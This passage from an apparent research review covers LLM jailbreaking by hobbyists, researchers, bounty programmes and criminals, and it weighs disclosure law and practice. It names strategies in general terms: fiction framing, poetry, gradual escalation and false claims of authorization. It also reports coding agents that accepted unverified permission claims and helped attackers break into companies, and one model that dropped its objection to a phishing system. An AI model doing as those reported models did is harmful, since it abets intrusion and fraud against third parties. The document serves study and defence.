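| Fictionalizing | Switching genres, re-storying, role-play | Borrow a familiar genre or character, or redirect a story that has already begun |
| Stratagems | Scattershot, meta-prompting | Keep retrying or start afresh, or ask the model itself for ideas |

Much of this overlaps with what the Italian students in Giarrusso and colleagues' experiment tried. A less familiar technique is Socratic questioning, in which the prober mentions a nationality, a religious symbol or a social class without using a slur, and sees whether the model supplies a stereotype on its own. One interviewee did this systematically, more like an audit than a prank, using a grid that crossed groups of people with types of question to learn whether a model was more likely to fail on gender than on race.

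Individual techniques went out of date quickly, some while the interviews were still going on, but the broader strategies lasted longer. The list of strategies already includes poetry, which one interviewee had used to get a model to explain how to raise the dead. Nearly three years later, Bisconti and colleagues found that poetry worked on many newer models. The list also includes gradual escalation, which Microsoft's researchers described as Crescendo in 2024. Hobbyists evidently knew about both methods before researchers measured them, although a few successful screenshots could not have shown how well either worked in general.

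One interviewee predicted this pattern, expecting attacks that depend on real ambiguity about what is appropriate to keep working longer than those that tell the model to disregard its instructions.

### Communities and Pliny the Liberator

At the time of the interviews, one interviewee estimated that "maybe at most like a dozen people on Twitter" were really active in the community. The interviewee compared the community's group chats to improvised comedy, because someone would post an odd result and the others would keep playing with the idea. People also shared findings on Reddit, Discord, Slack and TikTok.

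Some interviewees kept organized records, such as a spreadsheet that scored each model, but most left their prompts and results in screenshots and scattered notes, and several felt guilty about it. That is one reason blog posts that collected and explained other people's examples were so influential. Professional testers also depended on this material. One told the researchers that a company team had started with formal academic methods, then gone "back to square one" and done what Twitter users had been doing for six months.

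The best-known figure in the later community is Pliny the Liberator, the pseudonymous jailbreaker who claimed to have broken Fable 5, a claim Anthropic disputed. VentureBeat (2024) interviewed Pliny by direct message soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o. OpenAI had launched the model at about 10:30 a.m. California time, and Pliny had posted a jailbreak for it by 2:29 p.m. that day.

Pliny had started jailbreaking models about nine months earlier. The first motive Pliny gave was stubbornness: "I intensely dislike when I'm told I can't do something." Each new jailbreak felt like a personal victory over a company with far more money and staff, and also like freeing the AI.

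Pliny also had political reasons, hoping public jailbreaks would convince people that filters are mostly futile and that models would be better without their "chains". Pliny thought this would make AI more transparent, give people freer access to information, and make a future conflict between humans and sentient AI less likely. Jailbreaks also had everyday benefits, such as better jokes and songs, or help with medical and financial questions.

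Pliny started a Discord community called BASI with a handful of friends from Twitter, who challenged one another to extract the hidden instructions of customized chatbots. Its stated goals were to teach people about jailbreaking, advance research, and ultimately help bring about a benevolent superintelligence. Pliny earned a living from contract work, including some red teaming, and said that AI companies had been "quite impressed". The companies had sent Pliny many warnings but had never imposed a ban.

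Pliny told people who consider all this dangerous that finding weaknesses in public helps the companies fix them before anyone exploits them. But elsewhere in the interview, Pliny wants the companies to remove their filters, and every published jailbreak strengthens those filters if the companies fix it. Pliny also said that no company had ever fully fixed one of these jailbreaks, and that a few retries or changed words would always make it work again. If so, publishing them has given the public a working bypass while doing very little to help the companies.

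Other evidence suggests that publication does help defenders, at least against known prompts. Inie and colleagues report that many of the techniques in their interviews no longer worked on the most popular models by the time they published, partly because people had shared them openly. Piet and colleagues trained a detector largely on prompts that hobbyists had posted, and it caught nearly all familiar kinds of jailbreak. Pliny found that the most difficult systems were those that accepted only voice or had a strict filter that wiped the whole conversation, which suggests that filters can be of some use.

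Fixes make models worse for everyone else, as some of the early enthusiasts noticed. One complained that models had become more cautious and gave "kind of anodyne waffly answers", and another said they had an "incurable LinkedIn brain condition".

Only one of the 28 interviewees remembered being criticized for sharing jailbreaks, by someone who thought that publicizing them had created a new craze.

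### How a finding spreads

By 2025 the community was too big to follow through a few group chats. Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025), in *PrompTrend*, built software that searched Reddit, Discord, GitHub, Twitter and security forums for new jailbreaks. After removing duplicates and unusable files, they had 198 prompts from January to May of that year.

| Source | Prompts | Success rate in tests | Most common type |
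|---|---|---|---|
| Discord | 85 | 2.8% | Psychological |
| Reddit | 62 | 2.1% | Role-play |
| GitHub | 36 | 1.3% | Technical |
| Security forums | 15 | 1.7% | Mixed |

These four sources account for all 198 prompts, so none came from Twitter, although the software monitored it. Twitter had been the centre of the community two years earlier. People may have moved to Discord, where they can test an idea together in real time, or the software may have been bad at finding prompts on Twitter. The paper's data don't show which, and Discord's lead over the other sources could also reflect how well the software found prompts on each one.

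Gasmi and colleagues describe Discord as the place where people invent and refine jailbreaks before these move to slower, more formal sites. They may well be right, but they collected a single snapshot and did not follow any prompt from one site to another. Their diagram of a jailbreak moving from a forum through GitHub, Discord and Twitter to a wide audience on Reddit is hypothetical. The interviews are better evidence of how ideas spread, since participants described borrowing from one another, but they cover a much smaller and earlier community.

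The success rates are also easy to misread. The researchers put each prompt through 71 transformations, such as translating it, encoding it or adding an emotional appeal, and tried the results on nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Only 2% of the attempts produced harmful content. A prompt carefully worded for one model would often stop working after a change like this, so the 2% doesn't measure how often a hobbyist would succeed by copying the original. The rate was higher, at 11% to 17%, in the 22,152 tests that the team used to check its risk-scoring system.

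The comparisons between transformations are more useful. Emotional manipulation succeeded in 4.9% of attempts, Base64 encoding in 2.7%, and a simple letter-substitution cipher in 1.2%. Only 17% of the transformations had a success rate above 2% on more than one family of models, so a jailbreak that impresses people on Discord may fail on a different company's chatbot.

None of the prompts scored higher than 47 out of 100 on the team's risk scale, which combines potential harm, technical sophistication and popularity. Gasmi and colleagues take this to mean that people keep the most dangerous jailbreaks private. That is plausible, but a search of public sites can't confirm it, because the result would be the same if such jailbreaks were rare everywhere.

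### Are jailbreaks more elaborate than ordinary conversations?

In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) concluded that getting past a refusal doesn't take unusual effort, even though published jailbreaks are often long and strange. They assembled 2.2 million conversations from six public collections, including chats that people had chosen to share and two sets from red-teaming events at DEF CON, a hacker convention.

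A program scored the user's side and the chatbot's side of each conversation for toxicity. The researchers labelled a conversation a successful jailbreak if both sides scored above 0.5 out of 1, and an unsuccessful one if only the user's side did. About 110,000 conversations, or 5%, fell into one of these two groups, and the researchers treated the rest as normal.

They then measured the complexity of a sample of 103,981 conversations in 12 ways, including length, variety of vocabulary, ease of reading, and how predictable the text was to a language model. They compared the groups using a statistic called Cliff's delta. For length, every jailbreak is paired with every normal conversation, and the score is the share of pairs in which the jailbreak is longer minus the share in which it is shorter. A score of 0 means no overall difference, and 1 means that every jailbreak is longer than every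 normal conversation.

Of the 36 comparisons, 33 gave scores between −0.15 and 0.15, which the researchers considered negligible. The largest difference was in length, where successful jailbreaks scored 0.20 against normal conversations, meaning the jailbreak was longer in 60% of pairs, ignoring ties. Users' messages also did not become more complex over time, while the chatbots' replies became less toxic after June 2023, around the time OpenAI updated its models. Creo and colleagues conclude that there is a limit to how elaborate ordinary people's jailbreaks get, so defenders do not face an endless arms race with them. They warn that researchers could upset this balance by publishing more sophisticated attacks for others to copy.

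The weak point of the study by Creo and colleagues is how it identified jailbreaks. They deliberately judged conversations by what the participants wrote rather than by the user's intent, which is hard to measure. But toxic language is a poor substitute for intent. A user who swears at a chatbot and gets sworn at in return counts as a successful jailbreaker, even if the chatbot never refused anything. Someone who politely presents a dangerous question as academic research, as many of the Italian students did, would probably count as normal. So would anyone who used Socratic questioning, which depends on avoiding toxic words.

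Both mistakes make the two groups look more alike than they are. Suppose true jailbreaks are much longer than ordinary conversations, with a score of 0.5, but only a fifth of the conversations labelled as jailbreaks are real and the rest are rude exchanges of ordinary length. The measured score would be 0.1, and the researchers would report a negligible difference. Nobody knows the true proportion, so this doesn't prove that jailbreaks are more elaborate, but the study would probably have found little difference even if they were.

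The 12 measures also describe the surface of the text, which can be a poor guide to the effort behind it. A short, plain message can rest on an idea that took somebody weeks to find, and a long prompt can be pasted from Reddit with almost no work. The study does support the narrower conclusion that people who are abusive towards chatbots, or ask them for abusive material, mostly use ordinary language. This agrees with the British survey, in which getting round a refusal often meant just a casual second try.

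### Exposing bots

Some people probe a model because they suspect it is posing as a person. A social media user who thinks a language model is running a political account can reply by telling it to drop its task and do something silly instead. If the account complies, everyone reading the thread can see that it is automated. Strangers did much the same to the remote-work bot in September 2022, but they did it as a joke, and nobody had mistaken that bot for a human.

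Day, Jezierska and Woodgate (2026), in *IGNORE ALL PREVIOUS INSTRUCTIONS*, argue that exposing bots with such prompts is a form of civic resistance and even peace-building. They call it jailbreaking, although it is closer to prompt injection, since a cake recipe breaks no safety rule. They argue that when many accounts repeat the same hostile message, readers take it as a sign that many people believe it. Exposing one of the accounts as a bot leaves the message in place but changes how readers interpret it. It also doesn't require a moderator, which matters because social media companies have often been slow to act or short of staff.

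Day and colleagues add that mistakenly accusing a real person does very little harm, because the person will only be confused by the odd request. But a real person might also play along and post the recipe as a joke, and readers would then dismiss a genuine opinion as propaganda. As models get better at ignoring such instructions, people are also likely to mistake bots for humans more often, because a bot that passes the test will look more human than it did before, a risk Day and colleagues acknowledge.

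They make an argument but present no measurements. Their main example is a widely shared screenshot of an account with a Russian flag that posts about the war in Ukraine and then supplies a recipe for cupcakes. Nobody has verified the screenshot, and it would be easy to fake. They suggest that researchers study how often the method works and whether it changes what other readers believe.

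## What do researchers and professional testers seek, and what rules do they work under?

A few of the enthusiasts Inie and colleagues interviewed in the winter of 2022–23 already probed models for a living, and many more people do now. These professionals use much the same techniques as the hobbyists, but someone else decides what counts as a good result, and they often need permission.

### Papers, releases, evidence and prizes

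Academics need to publish, and reviewers like novelty. The easiest way to show novelty is to present a method that breaks models more often than the previous one did.

A company's own red team looks for problems before customers find them. It can switch the classifiers off, test a model months before release, and talk to the people who will fix what it finds. But its employer also wants to release the model, and outsiders may never learn what the team found. The work can also be unpleasant, and the Guardian's *Meet the AI Jailbreakers* (2026) describes a "deep emotional cost" for people whose job is to get a model to produce its worst output.

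Government testers such as the UK AI Security Institute have no product to sell. Officials want to know whether safeguards are improving and how much effort a bypass takes, so the institute reports the hours experts spent as well as their successes. It still relies on the companies' cooperation for early access to models.

The developer pays the other two groups, contractors and bounty hunters. Contractors usually get a fee for testing an agreed list of things in an agreed time, whether or not they find a flaw, and they want to be hired again. Bounty hunters get paid only if they succeed, as the company defines success, so they have reason to stop when success looks unlikely.

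If a salaried team with full access fails to find a universal jailbreak, that is fairly strong evidence that the model is hard to jailbreak this way, but if bounty hunters fail, it may be partly because the prize was too small.

### Twenty-two people who build the tests

Most published research on jailbreaks relies on datasets of harmful requests, which someone has to write or collect. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who had built such a dataset and ten who had reused somebody else's. They found 107 suitable people by searching Hugging Face and Papers with Code, two websites where researchers share data and code. They ranked these people by how often others had downloaded, bookmarked or cited their work, then invited the top 76, of whom 22 accepted.

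Fifteen of the interviewees were PhD students, one was an undergraduate and one was in high school. All had a background in computer science. Only three of the 16 people invited from industry agreed to talk, so the study is a good guide to academic red teaming but not to what happens inside AI companies.

They started for different reasons. One had seen Reddit users post ChatGPT's detailed answers about robbery. Another had found a forum where anonymous users discussed how to "tame" a humanlike chatbot, and collected the discussions as data. One wanted to check models against the European Union's AI Act, and another had entered a competition and kept going. Several cared mostly about fixing models. One said, "We really care about fixing vulnerabilities after red teaming," and found many attack methods too narrow to help with that.

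Twenty of the 22 interviewees saw red teaming as a search through a practically endless range of possible prompts for the ones that make the model fail. They try to limit API fees, and they measure the attack success rate and how much of that range they have covered. Some warned that coverage can look broader than it is, because an automated search may return hundreds of prompts that differ by only a few words. The other two treated red teaming as recognizing bad content, such as hate speech or a chatbot contradicting itself, and scored their results against labels fixed in advance.

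Alvarado Garcia and colleagues trace the split to people's training. They say the search view comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, and the other view comes from language processing. This looks doubtful, because only two of the 14 interviewees who named language models or language processing as their expertise took the other view.

 

Nineteen of the 22 tested only single messages, even though several said conversations matter. This is an awkward gap, because gradual approaches did much better in Li and colleagues' experiments.

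### Who decides what is harmful?

People who reuse a dataset also adopt its definition of harm. Several interviewees had drawn their requests from AdvBench, a 2023 collection of 500 harmful requests and statements, or from BeaverTails, which sorts its questions into 14 kinds of harm. Sometimes little else was available, and using the same questions makes it easier to compare a new method with older ones. But Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that people rarely challenged the categories afterwards.

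One interviewee, however, threw out 100 copyright prompts from a dataset called HarmBench after disagreeing with how its makers had labelled them. Others made their own choices with little outside guidance. One kept mostly requests for illegal advice, judging fake news about celebrities less severe. Another was building a dataset about social stigmas and kept the ones that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States.

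Some cases are hard to judge. Two interviewees couldn't decide whether a model that supplies the lyrics of an Ed Sheeran song has broken a rule. A researcher working abroad was unsure how to label questions about smoking cannabis, because the law there differed from the law at home. Differences between languages also make judgment harder. When one interviewee asked a model whether long hours on a phone would damage their eyesight, the English reply was harsh and sarcastic and treated the damage as certain, while the Chinese reply told them not to worry and to carry on.

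An answer can be hard to score even when everyone agrees that the request is harmful. A model may refuse in its first sentence and then help anyway, or it may willingly give instructions that would never work. One interviewee said that "jailbreaks aren't always as harmful as they seem", giving the example of a model that answers a question about bombs with fiction. Another said that only a professional could judge whether an answer about poison gas was accurate. Yet none of the 22 interviewees had worked with anyone outside computer science on red teaming.

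This affects every attack success rate that comes from such a dataset. If nobody on the team can tell correct chemistry from nonsense, the rate measures the model's willingness to answer, and a willing model with bad information may pose little danger. Hiring experts would help, but not at the current scale of testing. One interviewee helped run a competition that produced more than two million chats, far too many for people to read. Most teams therefore use other models as judges. One interviewee combined three automatic judges. The simplest only looked for harmful words and, the interviewee said, was often wrong.

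### Do jailbreak papers teach anything?

One of the 22 interviewees had grown tired of the subject. "We have found that it is all about rewriting prompts," the researcher said, adding that such work contributes little technically. The complaint reflects a machine-learning researcher's preference for new training methods, but others in the field have made it for better reasons.

In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, Javier Rando (2025) argued that jailbreak research was turning into a contest for higher scores. Everyone already knows that a determined person can break these models, so another method for doing so adds little. Rando made an exception for papers that reveal a new kind of weakness or test a new defence.

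The interviews give this complaint some support. One participant found that most of the more than 100 harmful actions in BeaverTails were the same few actions reworded. Another found the same problem in AdvBench. A method can therefore score well by succeeding on only a few distinct requests. Zhang and colleagues found that the score may also depend heavily on the judge.

Researchers usually defend work on attacks by pointing out that nobody can fix a weakness they don't know about, though this justifies the first paper on a weakness much better than the tenth. A stronger reason is that attacks can be used as experiments. Ye and colleagues, for example, imitated private reasoning to test an idea about how models recognize the source of a text. Their result would be interesting even if OpenAI had fixed the problem the next day.

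Papers that are dull on their own can also be useful together. Kirch and colleagues needed 35 attack methods to show that jailbreaks don't seem to share one internal mechanism, and they could hardly have done that if earlier researchers had stopped at five. This is a fair reason to collect attacks, though a short entry in a shared database would serve as well as a full paper.

### Competitions

A competition gives researchers access to thousands of strangers with different ideas, which a laboratory can't easily provide. Academic researchers ran one of the first large ones, HackAPrompt, in 2023. Its report, by Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues (2023), covers more than 600,000 prompts against three models, which the organizers used to build a taxonomy of prompt injection. In *A Taxonomy of Prompt Injection Attacks*, Schneier highlighted their finding that the most common successful strategy was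 to combine several instructions in one message.

At a White House-supported event at the DEF CON hacker convention in August 2023, more than 2,000 people took turns at laptops to probe models from eight companies. Many of the challenges had little to do with dangerous knowledge. For example, participants could earn points for getting a model to make false claims or do bad arithmetic.

Later competitions targeted agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which participants made 1.8 million prompt injection attempts against 22 agents. More than 60,000 succeeded, which is only about 3%, but an attacker can keep trying. The organizers turned some of the successful attacks into a benchmark for testing other agents.

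Competitors are volunteers who choose targets that look winnable or fun. An interviewee of Alvarado Garcia and colleagues who had organized jailbreaking challenges said of the resulting data, "You can never say this is representative because it's kind of a moving target."

### Bounties

Companies run bounties with narrower aims. For its first test of Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic offered invited participants up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5 to answer ten biology questions. Applicants had to be approved and sign a non-disclosure agreement, so the public might not learn of any successful jailbreaks reported to OpenAI.

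Anthropic awarded $55,000 in its public challenge of February 2025 and estimated that the 339 participants had spent 3,700 hours on it between them, which averages about $15 an hour. Nearly all of them earned nothing, and an experienced penetration tester could make far more from ordinary contracts. Participants presumably enjoy the problem, want the reputation or have time to spare. A criminal with a valuable target might try much harder.

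Companies use the results. Testers who attacked Anthropic's 2025 classifiers exposed the two weaknesses that led Cunningham and colleagues to redesign the classifiers. A bounty is much more useful for finding particular faults than for measuring risk, because the company can fix a fault whatever the finder's motives were.

In July 2026, when Fable 5 returned after its suspension, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a company that handles reports of security flaws for other firms. Security researchers can use it to submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks for review. Anthropic did not mention payments in the announcement. It also invited criticism of a draft scale for rating jailbreak severity, which it hopes other companies and governments will adopt.

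Researchers can use the programme to report ways past Fable 5's safeguards. But they can't normally use Fable 5 to look for flaws in another company's software for that company's bounty, because bug-bounty work is among the high-risk uses that the model's classifiers are meant to block.

### Permission to probe

People who join a bounty have permission to probe a model within the bounty's rules, but independent researchers often don't. OpenAI's 2024 usage policies banned people from bypassing its safeguards unless the company supported the work or the research followed its publication policy. Anthropic's 2025 policy required prior authorization. The usual penalty for breaking such terms is a warning or the loss of an account. Enforcement is uneven, and Pliny the Liberator, for example, received many warnings but no ban.

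Losing an account can end a research project. The power to suspend accounts also gives a company some control over who studies it. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, proposed that companies make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue people who do research in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend their accounts for the same work. Because a company might approve only friendly researchers, they suggested that independent bodies such as universities could help vet applicants, or that companies offer a transparent way to appeal.

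The second promise is harder to keep than the first because a company can take its time deciding whether to sue, but its monitoring has to react to an account that keeps asking about nerve agents before anyone knows who is using it.

Criminal law is a more distant worry, at least in the United States. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 forbids accessing a computer without authorization or exceeding authorized access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the second ban narrowly, so that it covers entering parts of a system that are off limits but not using permitted access for a bad purpose. A customer who types strange requests into a chatbot from their own account therefore seems unlikely to violate the act. Planting text that makes a stranger's agent hand over private files is legally riskier, because the tester reaches data that belongs to someone else.

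In 2022 the Department of Justice also told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Act for good-faith security research. That policy does not stop a company from suing, and a later administration can withdraw it. It concerns security flaws, so it may not cover a researcher who provokes a chatbot into racist answers to measure its bias.

Copyright law can affect this research because section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans people from breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, including software. The government considers requests for exemptions every three years. In 2024 it rejected a request to exempt research on bias and other harmful output from generative AI. The Copyright Office took the concern seriously but concluded that the researchers' real obstacles were account bans and terms of service, which an exemption could not remove. The next round is due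 in 2027.

Researchers' protections so far come mostly from companies' voluntary promises. In January 2026 HackerOne published a standard safe-harbour statement for AI research. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorized, but it doesn't protect researchers who want to study companies that haven't adopted it.

### Whether to publish

A researcher who finds a jailbreak has to decide whom to tell, and the custom in ordinary software security fits jailbreaks less well than software flaws. Under that custom, the researcher tells the maker privately, allows some time for a fix, and then publishes. Anthropic endorses the principle and quotes the US government's view that, in the vast majority of cases, "responsibly disclosing a newly discovered vulnerability is clearly in ..." But it makes this argument about software flaws, to explain why Fable 5 should be allowed to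 find some of them.

Jailbreaks are harder to fix than ordinary software bugs, which a company can usually correct in the code and send out as an update. A jailbreak exploits something the model learned, so a fix may block one wording and miss another. The same prompt may also work on models from several companies. Telling only one company leaves the others exposed, and publishing the prompt once that company has fixed the problem gives attackers a method that still works on other models.

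There are still good reasons to publish jailbreaks. Published examples help train detectors, as Piet and colleagues showed. Outsiders can check a company's claims about its safeguards only if people are free to report failures. Publicity also pressures companies that would prefer to do nothing.

Many researchers compromise by describing the principle and the success rates but withholding the working prompts, as Bisconti and colleagues did with their poems. Some offer the full version to the affected companies and to government institutes on request. Withholding the prompts makes the experiment harder for other scientists to repeat, and a researcher without an institution has to decide alone who should get a copy.

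One measure in Anthropic's draft severity scale is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score on this measure, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score zero. This is a reasonable way to estimate immediate risk, but it also means that the same flaw counts as more serious if a researcher goes public after a company ignores their report.

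### A jailbreak called Inception

Private reports only work if the company acts on them. A dispute that became public in December 2026 concerns a jailbreak with an unusually long written record.

In April 2025, the CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* warned of two methods that worked on several AI services. The centre, part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has long passed reports of flaws between researchers and software makers. One method, Inception, relies on getting the model to imagine a fictional scenario. Christopher Cullen, who wrote the note, credited David Kuszmar with discovering Inception and reported that various affected companies had changed their services to prevent the jailbreak.

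This was close to how disclosure is meant to work. A neutral body told several companies about a shared problem, and the public got a general description.

Fifteen months later, Kuszmar (2026) described several such weaknesses across nearly all the major models in *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side*, an article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. Kuszmar called for slower deployment, more transparency and large-scale safety research before anyone builds these systems further into society.

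The complaint about Anthropic followed. According to *Anthropic* (2026), a report on the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr, a researcher had found seven ways to jailbreak language models, two of which worked on Claude. The models had given instructions for making Molotov cocktails and methamphetamine, and advice on setting up a plant to enrich uranium for weapons. The researcher told Anthropic, which marked the two reports "resolved". A few days before the company's stock market launch, the researcher tried Inception again and found that the same prompts still worked on Claude. Anthropic did not answer messages about this. The researcher is evidently Kuszmar, since the site links to the IEEE Spectrum article and the jailbreak has the same name in both.

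This account comes from one side, and Anthropic does not appear to have answered it publicly by 5 December, the day the Greek report came out. Anthropic may not have been negligent. "Resolved" may have been true of the Claude models of the time, and the weakness may have come back when the company trained new ones. Anthropic may also have judged the answers too inaccurate, or too easy to find elsewhere, to justify urgent work.

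If the complaint is accurate, neither explanation accounts for the silence. The first explanation would also point to a gap in testing. Software companies routinely retest each new version for old bugs, and Anthropic could do the same, since it had the prompts. Kuszmar thinks even a basic blacklist would have stopped the prompts.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed a central body to route reports about AI flaws to every company they affect, and some independent researchers have asked for the same thing. The Inception case suggests that routing reports is not enough. CERT delivered the warning and collected the companies' replies, but replies from 2025 are weak evidence about a model released in 2026 unless somebody tests again.

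## What do attackers want from AI models, and how do they get it?

Researchers usually report a jailbreak so that somebody will fix it, while attackers have every reason to keep quiet about theirs.

Some attackers want a model to help them, for example by writing a program that steals passwords or sorting through stolen email. They use the model directly and may need a jailbreak to get past its safeguards. Other attackers want to make someone else's model hand over private files or do something its owner never requested, and for that they need prompt injection. There is much more evidence about criminals and spies who use models for help than about attackers of the second kind.

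### Logs that hackers left exposed

Most accounts of criminal AI use come from the AI companies, which see only what happens on their own services. In August 2026, Talos, Cisco's security research group, published a study based on the attackers' own files. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex leave a log of the user's prompts on the computer where they run. Talos collected these logs from hackers' machines, along with instruction files and finished programs. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, the hackers had exposed the files online by mistake.

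Talos researchers found three kinds of activity. Some people used a model to write malicious software. Some used it to expand a criminal business, such as a chatbot that cheats people out of cryptocurrency. Others looked for flaws in software and websites, and the researchers often couldn't tell whether these people had a client's permission or had only told the model they did.

Users usually got past the safeguards by claiming to have permission, and the model went ahead without proof. They said they owned the equipment, or that the work was part of a hacking competition or a bug bounty. Talos found no sophisticated encodings or other elaborate tricks. But some users split their work over several sessions, which hides the overall aim, and one fraudster saved a claim of permission in the model's memory so that it applied to every later conversation.

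The favourite technique of the Italian students in Giarrusso and colleagues' experiment was also to present the request as respectable work. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that he had hoped for more protection, but that the models were "in a tough spot" because they also have to help professional security testers.

The models were inconsistent about how much proof of permission they required. Several asked for a link to a bounty programme or a written agreement before they would continue. In one set of 64 sessions, the model refused to attack a working website without written authorization. In other conversations with the same user, it accepted a short claim of ownership and then guessed passwords. It tried about 1.9 million in one attack and never got in.

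### An objection that came too late

One user wanted software for a denial-of-service attack, in which many devices flood a website or network with traffic until it stops working. The user told the model it was for testing the protection on a home network, and after some discussion the model wrote it. The user then complained that devices weren't connecting properly, and mentioned Android TVs.

As more devices connected, the model began to object. The user insisted that the devices were all the user's own simulated computers, but the model kept objecting. By then it had already supplied a basic working version, and the user seemed to control nearly 2,000 televisions.

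The late refusal still had some use. This user understood little about programming and depended on the model for every repair, so each new fault led to another argument. But the model couldn't take back what it had already written, and the early messages had given it much less reason for suspicion than the later ones.

A model can also object in time and then drop the objection. Another user was building a mass-email system that could handle tens of millions of addresses. The model warned that the plan was close to phishing, because the messages implied that the recipients had accounts with a service many of them had never joined. The user replied that they were all former members. The model accepted this, concluded that "the ethical question evaporates", and invented its own innocent explanation for file names that suggested the addresses came from other companies.

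### How much skill still matters

Cisco Talos found that what users got from AI depended largely on the skill they already had. Experts built systems that found one previously unknown flaw after another, while novices got programs that technically worked but that they couldn't improve, or diagnose when they failed.

The people in between are the most interesting. The mass-email user knew the email business well but was a weak programmer. The resulting system never authenticated its messages properly during the recorded period, and Gmail eventually began to limit them. A French-speaking hacker with modest programming skills did better, using AI to turn public research on a known flaw into an automated system for stealing passwords and keys. The hacker collected data from 54 of the 9,180 internet addresses on the system's target list. That is only 0.6%, but 54 is a lot of victims for someone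 in whose files Talos found no sign of original research into software flaws.

Finding AI on a criminal's computer does not prove that the crime depended on it. One Turkish-speaking operator used AI to manage servers and had as many as 582 hijacked machines mining cryptocurrency, but nothing in the recovered conversations connected the AI to the mining software.

The study has two serious limits. It covers only people careless enough to expose their logs, and hackers who hide those files well may also use more elaborate jailbreaks. Talos also doesn't report how many attempts the models refused, so nobody can calculate a success rate. Someone who gave up after the first refusal would have left little to report. Cisco also sells security products, so it has an interest in Biasini's advice that companies shouldn't trust the models' own safeguards.

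### An amateur in fourteen companies

A case from June 2026 comes closer to a complete record of one attacker. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that OALABS, a malware research group, obtained more than 1,000 of the attacker's sessions with Claude Code and Codex. He had been running the agents on a server he had broken into. The server's owner noticed, copied his whole working folder and gave it to the researchers.

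The hacker's prompts were vague, and he left most of the work to Claude, which looked for weaknesses, wrote the code to exploit them and collected the data. When Claude hesitated, he usually claimed to be doing an authorized test or security research. The logs document break-ins at at least 14 companies. *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts* (Ahmed, 2026) compares these break-ins with an earlier theft of data from the Mexican government, in which the attackers had told an AI model that they were hunting for a bounty.

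Claude recorded nine policy violations in the 1,000 sessions and Codex recorded one. Not every session involved a crime, so this low rate makes detection look worse than it was. In one session, the attacker asked Claude to help with his résumé, which contained his full name and location. The researchers believe he is a young man in Addis Ababa.

Most of the ten blocks came when he asked how to make money from the stolen data. His cover story didn't explain these requests, since an authorized tester has no reason to sell a client's files. He eventually got a list of suggestions anyway, including extortion. Nothing in the logs confirms that he earned anything.

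This attacker got much further than Talos's novices, and his case is strong evidence that an amateur can now break into real companies. It also partly fits Talos's view of skill. The agent made up for his lack of technical knowledge, but he still couldn't hide his identity and perhaps couldn't turn a break-in into money.

### From tutorial to product

A jailbreak can also help a criminal build a reputation. Maor (2026), in *Cato CTRL Insights*, followed a Russian-speaking member of a cybercrime forum called Trim. In March 2026, Trim posted a free guide to six ways around Claude Opus's safeguards, openly saying the aim was to earn the forum's trust. By 21 June, Trim was advertising AI Pentest Checker, which scans a website for weaknesses and produces a report in under ten minutes. A jailbroken Claude Opus 4.8 dealt with the most serious weaknesses, and another company's model wrote the reports.

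The June post offered free access to the first 50 testers and asked for partners who could help make money from the platform. Maor reports no paying customers and no victims. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) made this sound like an established business by describing Trim as selling a commercial platform. The product also includes 14 ordinary scanning tools that work without a jailbreak, so it is hard to tell how much Claude adds.

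Trim said that the instructions given to Claude were adapted from a leaked system prompt for Fable 5. Maor considers this a significant escalation, arguing that the system prompt is the main source of Fable 5's rules about what it must never do. That overstates the prompt's importance. Fable 5's safeguards also include refusal training and separate classifiers, and Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its Claude apps anyway. Trim's product ran on Opus, and nothing in the account suggests that Trim had jailbroken Fable.

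Maor is more convincing about the speed of the change, which took about three months. The claim that the whole criminal underground is starting to follow Trim's example has much less evidence behind it, mainly one forum member's detailed reply confirming that the methods worked.

### What the AI companies report

The companies' own reports cover many more attackers than these cases do, though each company chooses which ones to describe.

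OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that attackers were mostly adding AI to what they already did. One organized scam network, apparently in Cambodia, used AI to work faster and make fewer mistakes. Accounts that OpenAI linked to Russian-speaking criminals tried to develop tools for stealing passwords and controlling other people's computers. According to IT Brew (2025), OpenAI said its models refused the requests that were "clearly malicious and lacked any legitimate application".

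This and Talos's account can both be right, though they seem to conflict. A model may reliably refuse requests that have no innocent use, but an attacker can avoid making them because most of the work in a break-in, such as scanning a server or repairing a script, has plenty of innocent uses.

Attackers also spread their work over several companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that they may use different models at different stages, along with ordinary websites and social media accounts. OpenAI therefore sees only part of many operations, but it continues to ban the accounts it finds. In August 2026 these included accounts used for romance fraud and fake investments in the Cambodian city of Poipet (TechRadar, *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*) and Russian accounts that promoted a fake index of national "sovereignty" (Paganini, 2026,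 *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*).

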